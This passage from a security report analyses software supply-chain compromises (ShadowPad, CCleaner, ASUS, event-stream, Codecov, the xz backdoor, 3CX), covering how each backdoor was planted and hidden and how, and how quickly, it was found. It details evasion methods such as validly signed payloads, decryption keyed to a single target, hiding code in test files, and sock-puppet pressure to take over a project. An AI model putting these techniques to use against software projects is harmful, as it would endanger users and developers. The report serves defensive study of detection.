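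On 31 January, Kaspersky told ASUS about the attack. ASUS's current updater was clean, which suggested no immediate risk of new infections, but a month later the company was still signing new software with one of the compromised certificates. Kaspersky was holding its findings for its conference in April. Tom's Guide's *Chinese Hackers Infect Asus, Software Makers* reports that the journalist Kim Zetter heard about them and published the story on 25 March. Otherwise, owners of affected computers would have waited about two weeks longer to learn of the attack.

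### ShadowPad and the search for other victims

The backdoor that Avast found on Piriform's computers had first been discovered in server management software made by NetSarang. According to Kaspersky's *ShadowPad* (2017), a financial institution asked Kaspersky for help in July 2017 after its security staff noticed strange DNS lookups from a system that processed financial transactions. Kaspersky traced the lookups to NetSarang's software, and NetSarang had never intended the software to make them.

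ShadowPad sent a lookup every eight hours that contained the names of the user, the computer and its network. According to *ShadowPad backdoor was spread in corporate networks through software update mechanism* (Paganini, 2017), if the attackers found the victim interesting, their server replied with a key that decrypted the rest of the backdoor. Kaspersky saw this happen at only one company, in Hong Kong. Every other installation stayed inactive but kept sending lookups. The bank's own staff spotted this traffic before Kaspersky analysed the software, so ShadowPad was discovered through an alert at a victim.

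Kaspersky announced the discovery of ShadowPad on 15 August 2017, the same day Piriform released the compromised version of CCleaner. By then, ShadowPad had been on Piriform's build server for about four months.

After discovering the ASUS malware, Kaspersky searched for programs with similar code. Its analysis system found that the ASUS malware and a few related samples were almost the only ones whose hidden code called a particular Windows networking library. The search turned up compromised but validly signed programs from three other vendors in Asia, including the makers of the video games Infestation and PointBlank. The antivirus company ESET was investigating some of the same cases and published first.

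In the games, the malicious code looked as if the developers had compiled it in themselves. A tampered version of the linker, the tool that joins pieces of compiled code into a finished program, had added it. This linker replaced a standard library with a malicious one, but only when the developer built a program with a particular name. Somebody had uploaded the linker to a public scanning service in late 2018, along with some of the poisoned games. Kaspersky then worked with several of the affected companies and found a newer version of ShadowPad on an internal network. It also studied a related backdoor that answers a specific web request, and used this behaviour to identify three more compromised companies in South Korea.

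The shared tools connect these cases but do not prove that one group was responsible for all of them. Investigators of the CCleaner and game company attacks found ShadowPad using a server at the same South Korean university, which is better evidence than the malware alone. MITRE's *ShadowPad* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that researchers once thought only one group used the backdoor but have since seen several Chinese groups use it.

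### The clocks for the three cases

| Case | Entry to discovery | Release to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetSarang, 2017 | unknown, at least 18 days | 17 days | at most 10 days |
| CCleaner, 2017 | 185 days | 28 days | 6 days |
| ASUS, 2018–2019 | unknown, at least 213 days | 213 to 242 days | 55 days |

The compromised version of CCleaner was released on 15 August, and we date its discovery to 12 September, when Morphisec warned Avast. We give a range for ASUS because only the month of the first poisoned update is known.

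NetSarang released its poisoned versions on 18 July and the backdoor was discovered on 4 August, according to SecurityWeek. CCIRC's *Software Compromised with Backdoor Trojan* (2017), a Canadian government alert, dates the poisoned installers to 17 July, so the attackers must have had access by then. A customer's question in NetSarang's support forum, *would the saved password be stolen?* (Hongya, 2017), links to the company's public notice on 14 August.

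Official catalogues are a poor guide to such dates. The international register of software vulnerabilities did not list the ASUS backdoor until almost seven years after Kaspersky found it (MITRE, *CVE-2025-59374*, 2025).

### What antivirus data can and cannot detect

The less each backdoor did on computers its operators were not targeting, the longer it went undiscovered after release. NetSarang's sent lookups from every installation and lasted 17 days. CCleaner's contacted a server from most installations and lasted 28 days. The ASUS backdoor stayed silent on computers outside its target list and lasted at least seven months. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the defenders also had different tools. But the number of infected computers clearly did not determine the order, since NetSarang had only hundreds of customers and the ASUS updates reached at least 70,000 machines.

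Telemetry is most useful once somebody knows what to look for. CCleaner's backdoor had a fallback domain for each month, which it looked up when its main server did not respond. Cisco Talos checked its DNS records and found that lookups of the August domain had risen sharply after the release. Cisco had held this evidence for weeks, but nobody could tell that the domain mattered until someone analysed the backdoor. In the ASUS case, Kaspersky could likewise count 57,000 affected customers soon after it had recognised a single file.

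Until malware is first recognized, a valid signature from a well-known company gives a scanner strong reason to leave the file alone. If security companies stopped trusting signatures, their products would flag large numbers of legitimate updates. Morphisec, Cisco and Kaspersky detected the malware despite its valid signatures by examining what the code did or how it was put together. Two of the three were using technology they had only just introduced, and attackers can't test their malware against a security product before its release.

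Attackers can also learn which products their victims use. The CCleaner backdoor sent its operators a list of each computer's installed programs and running processes. Cisco Talos pointed out that the operators could use this list to check that a second stage would go undetected on a particular machine before sending it. With 1.6 million computers to choose from, they could skip any that looked well defended.

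## event-stream and Codecov: found by individual users

Individual users found the compromises of event-stream in 2018 and Codecov in 2021. Developers traced an unexpected warning from a programming tool to malicious code in event-stream. A Codecov customer checked a downloaded script against its published checksum and saw that they did not match.

### How a volunteer took over event-stream

event-stream is a small JavaScript component for handling streams of data. Dominic Tarr wrote it in 2011 and later moved on to other designs, but it stayed popular. By 2018, 3,931 other packages in the npm registry used it, according to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018). Tarr had 422 packages on npm, and in the podcast interview Changelog's *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise* he said his maintenance of this one consisted of "basically ignoring it".

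Then a stranger using the name right9ctrl emailed him and offered to spend a few hours a week on the package. Nobody had offered before, and Tarr gladly handed the package over. In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018), he wrote that maintaining a popular package brought him nothing, that sharing publishing rights was common practice, and that the volunteer had seemed to want to help.

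From 4 September 2018, the new maintainer, right9ctrl, made a series of harmless changes, such as adding examples. On 9 September, right9ctrl added flatmap-stream as a dependency, a package that event-stream would download and use. Someone calling themselves Antonio Macias had published flatmap-stream a month earlier. It was still harmless, and it provided a function that Tarr had said in 2015 he would accept.

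A week later right9ctrl removed flatmap-stream and released the result as version 4.0.0, so the dependency no longer appeared in the latest source code. Most projects stayed on version 3, which still included it, because npm does not move projects to a new major version automatically. On 5 October a new release of flatmap-stream, 0.1.1, contained the malicious code, and new installations of event-stream 3.3.6 fetched it without any further change to event-stream.

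### Code for a single app

The attacker hid the code in flatmap-stream's minified file, a compressed copy that computers run and people rarely read, and left it out of the readable source. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the code loaded encrypted data from a file disguised as test material, then tried to decrypt it using the description of whatever project was running the code, which npm supplies automatically. The right key was "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", the description of Copay, a bitcoin wallet made by the payment company BitPay. In other projects the decryption failed and the code did nothing more.

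When Copay's developers built a release, the decrypted code altered another component of the app. On users' devices, the altered component looked for accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to the attacker's server. Copay first said that no public release contained the code, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did.

### The warning

The malicious code did its decryption with createDecipher, a function in Node.js, the software that usually runs JavaScript programs outside the browser. Node.js's documentation advises against using it because it turns a password into a key in a weak way. Version 11.0.0 also began to print a warning whenever a program called the function, a change that takes up one line in the long release notes, Snell's *Node.js 11.0.0 (Current)*. Node Weekly (2018) announced that version on 25 October, when the poisoned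 flatmap-stream was 20 days old. An attacker who tested the code on an earlier version would have seen no warning.

The warning appeared in projects that had nothing to do with bitcoin because the event-stream code could detect Copay only by attempting the decryption, which meant calling createDecipher in other projects too. The code suppressed the error when the decryption failed, but not the warning from Node.js. The ASUS backdoor, by contrast, had selected its targets silently by comparing hardware addresses with a list.

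On 29 October the developer Jayden Seric saw the warning while using nodemon, a tool that restarts a program whenever its files change. Seric reported it as an ordinary bug in *Deprecation warning at start*, a public issue on nodemon's page on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The warning appeared when Seric ran a program with nodemon but not when Seric ran the same program without nodemon. Other users had the same problem, and one posted a stack trace, a list of the function calls that had led to the warning. The first entry was flatmap-stream's minified file, and event-stream was further down.

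A user called FallingSnow followed the trace and found "some very strange code that looked like an obfuscated payload". On 20 November FallingSnow reported the discovery in an issue on event-stream's page, asking why right9ctrl had access. Nobody yet knew what the code was for. Another user, maths22, worked that out by trying the descriptions of npm packages as keys until Copay's worked. The story spread on social media on 26 November, and npm removed the malicious package the same day.

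Tarr could not remove the bad version himself because, shortly after handing over event-stream, he had given up about 340 old packages and his remaining access to this one. He told Changelog that if he had kept his access, he would have withdrawn that version and the case would probably never have made the news.

One commenter on the nodemon issue wrote that two letters had made the difference, because the recommended function, createDecipheriv, gives no warning. Switching to it would have taken slightly more than two letters, since it doesn't derive the key from a password and needs an extra input, but that would have been easy for someone who had already hidden one encrypted program inside another. Snyk thinks the code would probably have stayed hidden for a long time without the warning. But once Node.js printed it, anyone who used nodemon with the new version could see it, not only FallingSnow.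 According to Snyk's timeline, another user filed reports with both projects on 19 November.

### Codecov's altered script

Codecov, a San Francisco company, measures how much of a program's code its tests cover. It had 29,000 customers, according to CyberScoop. Many used its Bash Uploader, a script that their build systems downloaded from Codecov and ran to send in test results.

The attacker found the key to Codecov's online storage in a public Codecov Docker image, a ready-to-run software package built in layers. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), the key was missing from the final layer but still readable in an earlier one. With the key, the attacker could change the script that customers downloaded without touching the source code on GitHub.

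Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reproduces the one line the attacker added. It sent the address of the customer's code repository and all the build system's environment variables to a server outside Codecov. These variables are settings that a build system passes to the programs it runs, often including passwords and access keys. The command printed nothing, gave up after half a second and ignored any error, so the customer's build continued normally even if the attacker's server did not respond.

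The tampering began on 31 January 2021. Codecov counted 108 separate periods before 1 April during which customers received the altered script. Reuters' *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites* (2021) reported, citing investigators, that the hackers had used the script to gain restricted access to hundreds of customers' networks.

### The checksum that did not match

A checksum is a digest that a publisher posts so users can check their copies of a file against it. With the widely used SHA-256 method, "hello" gives a 64-character string starting with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one starting with 185f8db3.

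On the morning of 1 April, a Codecov customer computed the checksum of the Bash Uploader script and found that it differed from the value on GitHub. The customer emailed Codecov, which removed the line the attacker had added. The comparison exposed the change because the checksums were on GitHub, and the stolen key gave access to the storage that held the script but not to GitHub. An attacker who controlled both could have posted a new checksum to match the altered script.

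Most customers had little reason to make the comparison. They normally ran the script with a single command that downloaded and executed it immediately, without saving a file to check. Codecov admitted that it had not properly documented the checksum method. Even its later instructions, in Codecov's *[Deprecating] Bash Uploader*, required the user to save the script, read the version number inside it, fetch the checksums for that version and compare them.

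Other customers used Codecov's integrations with build services, which downloaded the same script. According to Codecov's *Releases*, the GitHub integration did not verify the script's checksum until version 1.4.0. On 29 April, two weeks after Codecov announced the attack, Stinner (2021) pointed out in *Code coverage on the CI* that even the Python programming language's build tests were still running the script without validating it.

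The timing of a check also mattered. The 108 periods of tampering averaged almost two a day, and the script was clean between them. A customer who checked it once, while it was clean, would have found a match and might have trusted it from then on. Reliable protection required checking every download before running it. If many customers had done that, one of them would almost certainly have reported a mismatch before April.

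Codecov's automated version of the comparison soon produced false alarms. On 20 April the new test in version 1.4.0 stopped a user's builds and displayed an instruction to contact Codecov's security staff immediately, according to Lightrun's *Action failed*, a copy of the user's GitHub issue. The script's checksum was correct, but the published list included a second file, which seems to have made the test fail. In July another user's mismatch looked to a Codecov maintainer like a timing problem during a release, according to a second issue copied by Lightrun. A user who has seen several false alarms may well assume that the next mismatch is another one.

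### The clocks for the two cases

| Case | Entry to discovery | Release to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | at least 77 days | 46 days | same day on GitHub, 6 days to wide publicity |
| Codecov, 2021 | at least 60 days | 60 days | 14 days |

For event-stream, the first column starts with right9ctrl's first known change on 4 September, though Tarr may have granted access somewhat earlier. The second starts on 5 October, when the malicious version of flatmap-stream came out. In its report, npm mentions only 9 September, when right9ctrl added the dependency, and says it learned of the problem on 26 November. Counting between those two dates would give 78 days instead of the 46 in the second column.

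FallingSnow's issue was public from the start, but few people noticed it. BitPay learned of the malicious code only on 26 November, so Copay's users had no warning for six days after the discovery.

At Codecov, the altered script reached customers on the first day of known access, so the compromise stayed hidden for 60 days by either measure, from first access or from first delivery to customers. The attacker could have copied the key from the public image earlier. CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirms the dates. Codecov told customers on 15 April and gave them details of the stolen variables on 29 April.

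Codecov said it had waited two weeks to give accurate information. Removing the added line had stopped further thefts, but the attacker could still use any stolen password that a customer had not replaced. Codecov eventually advised anyone who had run the script without checking it to replace every password and key in their build system. It could have given that advice before it knew which secrets the attacker had taken.

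### Passive observation and active checks

Seric was not looking for an attack. Such a passive observation is possible only if the malicious code does something a user can see, which attackers try hard to prevent. Somebody must then care enough to report it, and somebody must be able to trace the cause. For event-stream, the first report of the warning came 24 days after the poisoned release, and FallingSnow recognised the attack 22 days after that. In between, the warning looked like a minor maintenance problem. If nodemon's developers had stopped using event-stream, the warning would have disappeared from their tool, but the malicious code would have remained in many others. A passive observation also exposed the xz backdoor in 2024, when a developer investigated slow logins.

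The Codecov customer's checksum comparison could reveal the tampering even if the attacker made no mistakes, because the added line would change the checksum however well it was disguised. But such a check works only if the correct checksum is stored where the attacker cannot alter it, and if somebody makes the comparison while the tampered file is in place and takes a mismatch seriously.

Neither method would have worked well in the other case. Codecov's customers had almost nothing unusual to see, although those who monitored outgoing connections might have noticed their build systems contacting an unfamiliar server. For event-stream, an ordinary checksum would have matched, because npm delivered exactly the files the publishers had uploaded.

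Tarr suggested a different comparison, checking published packages against a clean rebuild. This could have exposed flatmap-stream because the malicious code was only in the minified file. He acknowledged that the attacker could also have put the code in the source, where perhaps nobody would have noticed it. An active check can find only the kind of discrepancy it tests for, whereas Seric's warning came from a change to Node.js unrelated to supply-chain attacks.

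Active checks can run automatically, without depending on one careful customer. Registry scanners now check newly published packages this way. Codecov was in the best position to run such a check because it controlled both the script it distributed and the checksums on GitHub. A small program that compared the two every few minutes would probably have caught the tampering on the first day. After the attack, Codecov set up alerts for any change to the script.

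## The xz backdoor: found through a slow login

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in xz, a set of open-source compression tools that comes with most Linux systems. The attacker had become a maintainer by offering to help, as in the 2018 event-stream compromise, but spent more than two years preparing instead of about a month. Other symptoms had already made Freund suspicious when he measured the half-second login delay that most retellings credit for the discovery.

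### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained xz for close to 20 years, mostly alone and as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch (a proposed change to the code) to the project's mailing list. It was harmless, and the ones that followed seem to have been harmless too, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Collin first accepted one of Jia Tan's patches in February 2022.

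That April a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Jia Tan's patches were waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Kumar then wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens sympathized and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

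The attackers probably invented Kumar and Ens. *Closing the Chain* (2025), a study of three major software security incidents, lists both as suspected "sock puppets". The journalist Brian Krebs noted that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. Their rudeness raised no alarm because open-source volunteers are used to it. Freund, a maintainer of the database PostgreSQL, said on the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024) that he had seen people behave worse under long-established addresses. He also suspected that the group had started by courting several projects, and investigators later looked into this.

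By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and published a first release in March 2023. Two days after that release, Jia Tan began receiving bug reports about xz from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with unusual input. In June an otherwise unknown "Hans Jansen" contributed code that used indirect functions, a feature the backdoor later relied on, which lets a program choose the fastest version of a routine as it starts. In July Jia Tan disabled indirect functions in the OSS-Fuzz tests, giving a plausible technical reason.

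These steps look suspicious mainly in hindsight. Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), so a reviewer would have had to pick out a few preparatory changes from a lot of useful work. Even after the discovery, *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) could not establish whether an odd-looking change from November 2021 was related to the backdoor.

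### From a test file to the login server

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the malicious code to the repository, hidden in test files. Developers need damaged and malformed files to test compression software. A note in the project had long explained that many of these files were made by hand and had no more readable source, so a reviewer who opened one would have expected unreadable data.

The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 with a modified build script that unpacked the code and inserted it into the program. The script was only in the release archive, the packed copy of the source code that Linux distributions download. A distribution, such as Debian, Fedora or Ubuntu, is a complete operating system assembled from thousands of separate projects. Release archives normally contain some build files that the repository lacks, so one more did not look strange. *xz backdoor*, which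 Collin wrote as Larhzu, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the archives of both backdoored versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, so their signatures were valid.

A build from the repository did not contain the backdoor, so comparing the release with the repository, as Dominic Tarr suggested after event-stream, could have exposed the difference. But Freund thought the attackers could have put everything in the repository without anybody noticing, in which case the comparison would have shown no difference.

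The script inserted the backdoor only on Linux for 64-bit PCs, and only during the build of a package in the format used by Debian or by Fedora and its relatives. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, suspected that the second condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

The attackers' target was sshd, the program that accepts remote logins on most Linux servers. It does not use xz itself. Debian and several other distributions, however, modify it to tell systemd, the program that starts and supervises a system's services, when it is ready. The systemd library that sends this message depended on liblzma, the library at the core of xz, so liblzma was loaded into sshd as well. From there the backdoor worked in these steps:

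1. While sshd was starting, the system ran liblzma's code for choosing indirect functions, which the attackers had replaced.
2. The backdoor checked that it was inside sshd, that sshd had started in the normal way, and that no debugger was watching.
3. It searched the lists of function names in memory for the ones it needed. This was the slow part.
4. It waited for the system to look up a function that sshd uses to check login keys, and substituted its own.
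5. If a login attempt carried data that only the attackers' secret key could produce, it ran the command they had sent, without any login. It passed all other attempts to the genuine function.

The attackers would have connected to the victim's server themselves, so the xz backdoor, unlike SUNBURST and the CCleaner backdoor, did not have to contact its operators. That connection would hardly stand out on a server that receives logins from all over the world.

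### Memory errors, then processor use

Freund ran Debian's unstable version, which gets new software first. Around 27 February, three days after the release of 5.6.0, some of his automated PostgreSQL tests began to fail. They used Valgrind, a tool that reports improper memory access. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he said he looked into the errors but could not work out the disguised build steps in the time he had. He suppressed the warning and hoped the next version would fix it.

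About a month later, he was testing a colleague's change to PostgreSQL that slowed one important kind of work by 1 or 2%. Other activity on the machine could hide such a small difference, so he needed it to be idle, but his results still varied too much. He looked at the list of running programs and saw sshd briefly use a lot of processor time. Automated attackers were constantly trying to log in over the internet, but they were using invalid usernames, which sshd should have rejected almost at once. In NPR's *One engineer may have saved the world from a massive cyber attack*, he said he was annoyed at first because he was trying to do something else.

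After several hours of benchmarking, he ran a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. Most of the time went to liblzma, which should have had no part in a login, and the profiler could not identify the functions that were running. This seemed familiar, but he could not say why until he remembered the Valgrind errors. His saved command history showed what he had examined in February.

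The rest of the investigation took a few days. The backdoor turned itself off when Freund started sshd from the command line, and it sometimes disappeared when he rebuilt the package. He eventually found that it stayed active if he started sshd with almost none of the usual settings. Even a request for sshd's help text then took about half a second, compared with a hundredth of a second when the backdoor was inactive. He could therefore change one condition, request the help text and tell from the delay whether the backdoor was running.

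Freund first suspected a break-in at Debian, because the code he had downloaded from xz's repository built without the backdoor. Then he found the malicious script in xz's own release archives. He had also noticed that version 5.6.0 included new test files that no test used. Jia Tan, who had added them, was also the project's contact for security problems, so on 28 March Freund reported the backdoor to Debian and to a private mailing list for distributions' security staff instead of to the project. Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, says that Debian's security team sent it the findings and that its own staff assessed them in confidence. Freund disclosed the backdoor publicly on 29 March.

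### The half-second delay

Freund wrote in his announcement that one failed login took 0.299 seconds with a clean liblzma and 0.807 with the backdoored one. News coverage focused on this delay. Morphy and Franco, in *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor found in widely used*, reported that he had noticed a delay of 600 milliseconds during routine tests, and quoted a tweet crediting "an engineer debugging a 500ms delay" with saving the web.

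Freund corrected this account on the day of the announcement. Writing as andresfreund in *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he told a reader that he "didn't even notice it during logging in". He later agreed with the Microsoft podcast's host that the popular version was a myth. He said the delay was real, but that he measured it only after he had seen the processor use and the nameless code in the profile. His announcement may have added to the confusion, because he described the backdoor's search through function names as the slow step that had made him look.

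The same half second of computing caused both the delay and the processor use, so the popular version is roughly right about the cause. But it suggests that anybody who logged in to an affected server could have discovered the backdoor by paying attention. Many people presumably logged in to affected machines during those weeks, and a half-second wait has many innocent explanations, such as a slow network. The processor use was harder to explain away, but hardly anybody would have seen it. Freund said an open web browser would have been enough to hide it.

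### What had to coincide

Freund wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences". The table lists the main ones, mostly from his interviews, with an estimate of how likely other developers were to encounter them.

| Condition | What it contributed | Would another developer have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's unstable version | It included 5.6.0 within two days | Yes, many developers use it or something similar |
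| Valgrind tests with a particular compiler setting | They produced the memory errors | Yes, Fedora had just made the setting its default |
| A benchmark that needed an idle machine | He looked for stray processor use | Rarely |
| Slower server processor cores, with the automatic speed boost off | Each burst of activity lasted longer | Slower cores often, the boost turned off rarely |
| A machine open to the internet | Strangers' login attempts kept triggering the backdoor | Yes, on countless servers |
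| Password logins turned off | He could not blame the work of checking passwords | Yes, on many servers |
| Version 5.6.0 instead of 5.6.1 | The backdoor still had faults and readable names | Only for about a month |
| Memory of the earlier errors | It connected the two symptoms | Only if they had met both |

The compiler setting keeps frame pointers, markers that help a profiler work out which function called which. As Freund understood it, the backdoor was written for programs without them, so it looked in the wrong place in memory when they were present. He told Oxide and Friends that he used the setting because it makes profiling easier. A commenter in *Don’t forget all of this was discovered*, paraphrasing one of his social media posts, wrote that he no longer remembered why he had set it.

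Other people saw the memory errors too. Valgrind was reporting them on Red Hat's distributions by 4 March. Jia Tan had been emailing one of Fedora's packagers since 27 February, urging an update to the new version, so the packagers told Jia Tan about the errors. They also worked around the problem by building xz without indirect functions, which the backdoor needed. On 9 March Jia Tan published version 5.6.1, with corrected backdoor files and an innocent-sounding explanation of why the test data had changed. Reporting a symptom to the project therefore gave the attacker a chance to remove it.

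The distribution Gentoo saw crashes on the day 5.6.0 was released, but they were probably not a missed chance to find the backdoor. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Gentoo's sshd did not load liblzma, and the crashes seem to have come from an ordinary bug in the new indirect functions. This explanation is better than the one in Hackaday's *Security Alert*, which described the crashes as the first sign of the backdoor.

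The idle machine was therefore the rarest and most important condition in the table, because the memory errors alone had not led anyone, including Freund, to the backdoor. He doubted that he would have solved the problem the second time if he had not seen it before. He might also have missed the backdoor if he had installed 5.6.1, which Debian adopted on 27 March, the day before his report.

Someone else could still have found the backdoor without the conditions that led to Freund's discovery. A server administrator might have wondered about sshd's processor use without ever having run Valgrind. Asked how long the backdoor would otherwise have lasted, Freund said that he went back and forth, but did not think "it would have been years". People pay more attention to sshd than to most programs, but many tolerate high processor use, and the constant login attempts from the internet can easily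 seem to explain it.

Freund was much less confident about an improved version. The search took so long because the attackers had disguised the function names, which slowed every comparison, and because they looked up far more names at the start than they needed. He estimated that a minimal version might have added only tens of milliseconds. If a later release had cut the delay to a few milliseconds, he thought the most realistic way to find the backdoor would have been to investigate a break-in that used it.

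A security measure also made the backdoor easier to notice. Distributions build sshd so that the table directing its calls to outside functions becomes read-only once the program has started. The attackers therefore had to change the table during start-up, and because ordinary function calls don't yet work reliably at that stage, they needed a complicated workaround. Freund had been sceptical of such protections because they slow programs down and a skilled attacker can get around them. After xz he valued them more, because getting around them may produce something a defender can notice.

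He wrote on social media that "we got unreasonably lucky here", according to NPR, but Bryan Cantrill, a host of Oxide and Friends, gave more of the credit to his persistence.

### The clocks

| Clock | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to discovery, from the first patch | 29 October 2021 | 28 March 2024 | 881 days |
| Entry to discovery, from the first known direct change to the repository | 30 December 2022 | 28 March 2024 | 454 days |
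| Release to discovery | 24 February 2024 | 28 March 2024 | 33 days |
| Discovery to disclosure | 28 March 2024 | 29 March 2024 | 1 day |

The first two rows differ because anyone can send a patch to an open-source project, so it is debatable whether the first patch counts as access. We use 881 days as the length of the operation and 454 days as the time Jia Tan had a maintainer's powers. For most of both periods, xz probably contained nothing malicious to find, since the hidden code entered the repository only on 23 February 2024, 34 days before the discovery. By contrast, SolarWinds' own security staff could have caught the intruders on the company's network long before the first poisoned release.

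The end date is the day Freund privately reported the backdoor. He had been sure for a few days that something was badly wrong, so the time from release to discovery could be slightly shorter and the delay before disclosure slightly longer. Some people criticised him for keeping it private even briefly, because attackers might have been using the backdoor at the time. He wanted distributions to have clean packages ready first because he feared that other criminals would quickly learn to use it. Researchers later showed that using it required the attackers' secret key, but nobody knew that then. To fix the problem, distributions only had to return to an earlier version of xz.

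Freund, a developer, discovered the backdoor after he noticed sshd's processor use. The Valgrind errors came 30 days earlier, but he set them aside, so they count as a missed sign, like the first alert in the invented hospital case.

### How close stable versions came

Distributions try out new software in development versions before including it in the stable ones that most servers run. Debian added xz 5.6.0 to its unstable version on 26 February and to its testing version, the basis of the next stable one, on 5 March. Its stable version stayed on xz 5.4. Fedora's permanent development version, Rawhide, and openSUSE Tumbleweed also received the backdoored release, but Red Hat's commercial Linux did not.

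Red Hat announced that the Fedora 40 beta included the poisoned xz, but a reader commenting on Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094* pointed out that, according to Red Hat's advisory, the Fedora 40 builds did not appear to be affected. The packagers' workaround could explain the discrepancy. They had built xz without indirect functions, so a system could have had the poisoned version without a working backdoor.

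The attackers were also trying to get the backdoored version into major Linux distributions. On 25 March the Hans Jansen account reappeared and asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and several other unknown accounts supported the request. Debian did so two days later. On 28 March, the day of Freund's private report, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take the new version from Debian. Ubuntu's next long-term release, 24.04, was due in April. Companies run such releases on their servers for years, and if the request had succeeded, many would have installed the backdoor in a routine upgrade. Will Dormann, a security analyst whom Morphy and Franco quote, thought the result would have been "catastrophic to the world".

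The backdoor would not have reached every Linux server at once, because organisations upgrade gradually. Those using Debian's stable version would have kept xz 5.4 until the next stable version came out. A change to systemd was also about to close the backdoor's route into sshd. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library should load liblzma only when needed, which would not have happened inside sshd, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. A distribution that had already settled on an older systemd for its spring release would have remained exposed, but later releases would not, unless the attackers found another route.

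Freund thought this change had hurried the attackers. That would explain why they released a backdoor that was slow and caused errors, and why they added test files a day before the release without any test that used them. The dates only partly fit this explanation. The formal proposal came five days after 5.6.0, so it could have hurried that release only if the attackers had noticed two earlier mentions of the idea in late January. The proposal's timing fits better with the second version and the pressure on Debian in late March. The approaching spring releases gave the attackers a reason to hurry regardless of the change.

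Freund described the systemd work as an example of the value of reducing risks before any specific threat is known. The developer who proposed it said the aim was to shrink the files that Linux loads at start-up. If the work did hurry the attackers, that developer helped expose the backdoor without knowing about it.

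## 3CX and X_TRADER: flagged by endpoint detection

In March 2023, security products blocked a compromised telephone app on customers' computers for about three weeks before anyone announced an attack. Its maker, 3CX, says more than 600,000 companies use its software. Few people would have seen the symptom that led one developer to the xz backdoor, but many saw the 3CX alerts. Most of them, including 3CX, took the alerts for false alarms. Investigators later found that the attackers, whom Mandiant and CrowdStrike link to North Korea, had reached 3CX through X_TRADER, a trading program whose compromise had gone unnoticed for well over a year.

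### From the first alerts to the confirmation

The poisoned Windows versions of the 3CX app came out after 3 March, according to Mesazona's *Supply chain attack on 3CX customers* (2023), a repost of Kaspersky's account. VMware detected the first connections to the attackers' servers on 6 March. Palo Alto Networks' *3CXDesktopApp Supply Chain Attack* reports that its endpoint detection product blocked hidden code in the app at 127 customers between 9 and 30 March. Several users had reported alerts by mid-March, but most believed the alerts were false, according to BlackBerry (2023).

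On Wednesday 22 March another security company, SentinelOne (2023), began to see a spike in alerts about the app. Its product stopped the compromised installers from running and quarantined them by default. The security company Huntress dates the start of these detections to 21 or 22 March.

Over the following week, customers wrote on 3CX's forum that SentinelOne had removed their telephone app. Moderators seemed to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that the company had tested the app on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, and concluded that SentinelOne's alert was false because the scan found nothing. 3CX repeated the test a few days later with the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain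 attack was a false positive* (2023), an extract from the interview.

On 29 March CrowdStrike (2023) reported malicious activity from the signed app and contacted 3CX. SentinelOne published its own findings that evening. On 30 March 3CX confirmed that two Windows versions and several Mac versions were affected, and told customers to use its web-based app instead.

3CX at first blamed FFmpeg, a library bundled into its app, and Galea suggested that the infection came from further up the supply chain. FFmpeg's developers replied that they distribute only source code, so the malicious compiled file could not have come from them. 3CX's update of 1 April starts with reports it received on 29 March and omits the alerts it had already checked and dismissed. The company later admitted that its alert handling "needed significant improvement" and set up a new procedure for reporting antivirus warnings.

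### Why a signed app set off alarms

The attackers had broken into the systems that build 3CX's app, so the finished packages carried valid signatures. The Mac version had also passed Apple's automated malware check, according to *Smooth Operator* (2023), a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

A file in the Windows package kept a valid Microsoft signature even after the attackers added code to it. A Windows program file contains its own signature, so the digest used to check that signature has to leave out the part of the file where it is stored. Code added there doesn't affect the check. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) identifies the attackers' tool as SigFlip.

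When a user started the Windows app, it loaded an altered copy of the FFmpeg library, which decrypted the code hidden in the Microsoft file and ran it in memory. After a delay, that code fetched icon files from GitHub in which the attackers had hidden the addresses of their command-and-control servers, at the end of each file. The app then contacted a server and could receive a program that collected browsing history, which Huntress thinks may have helped the attackers choose their victims. Kaspersky found another backdoor on fewer than ten machines, according to BTW Media.

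A telephone app has no obvious reason to run code hidden inside another file, and behavioural detection reacts to such actions no matter who signed the program.

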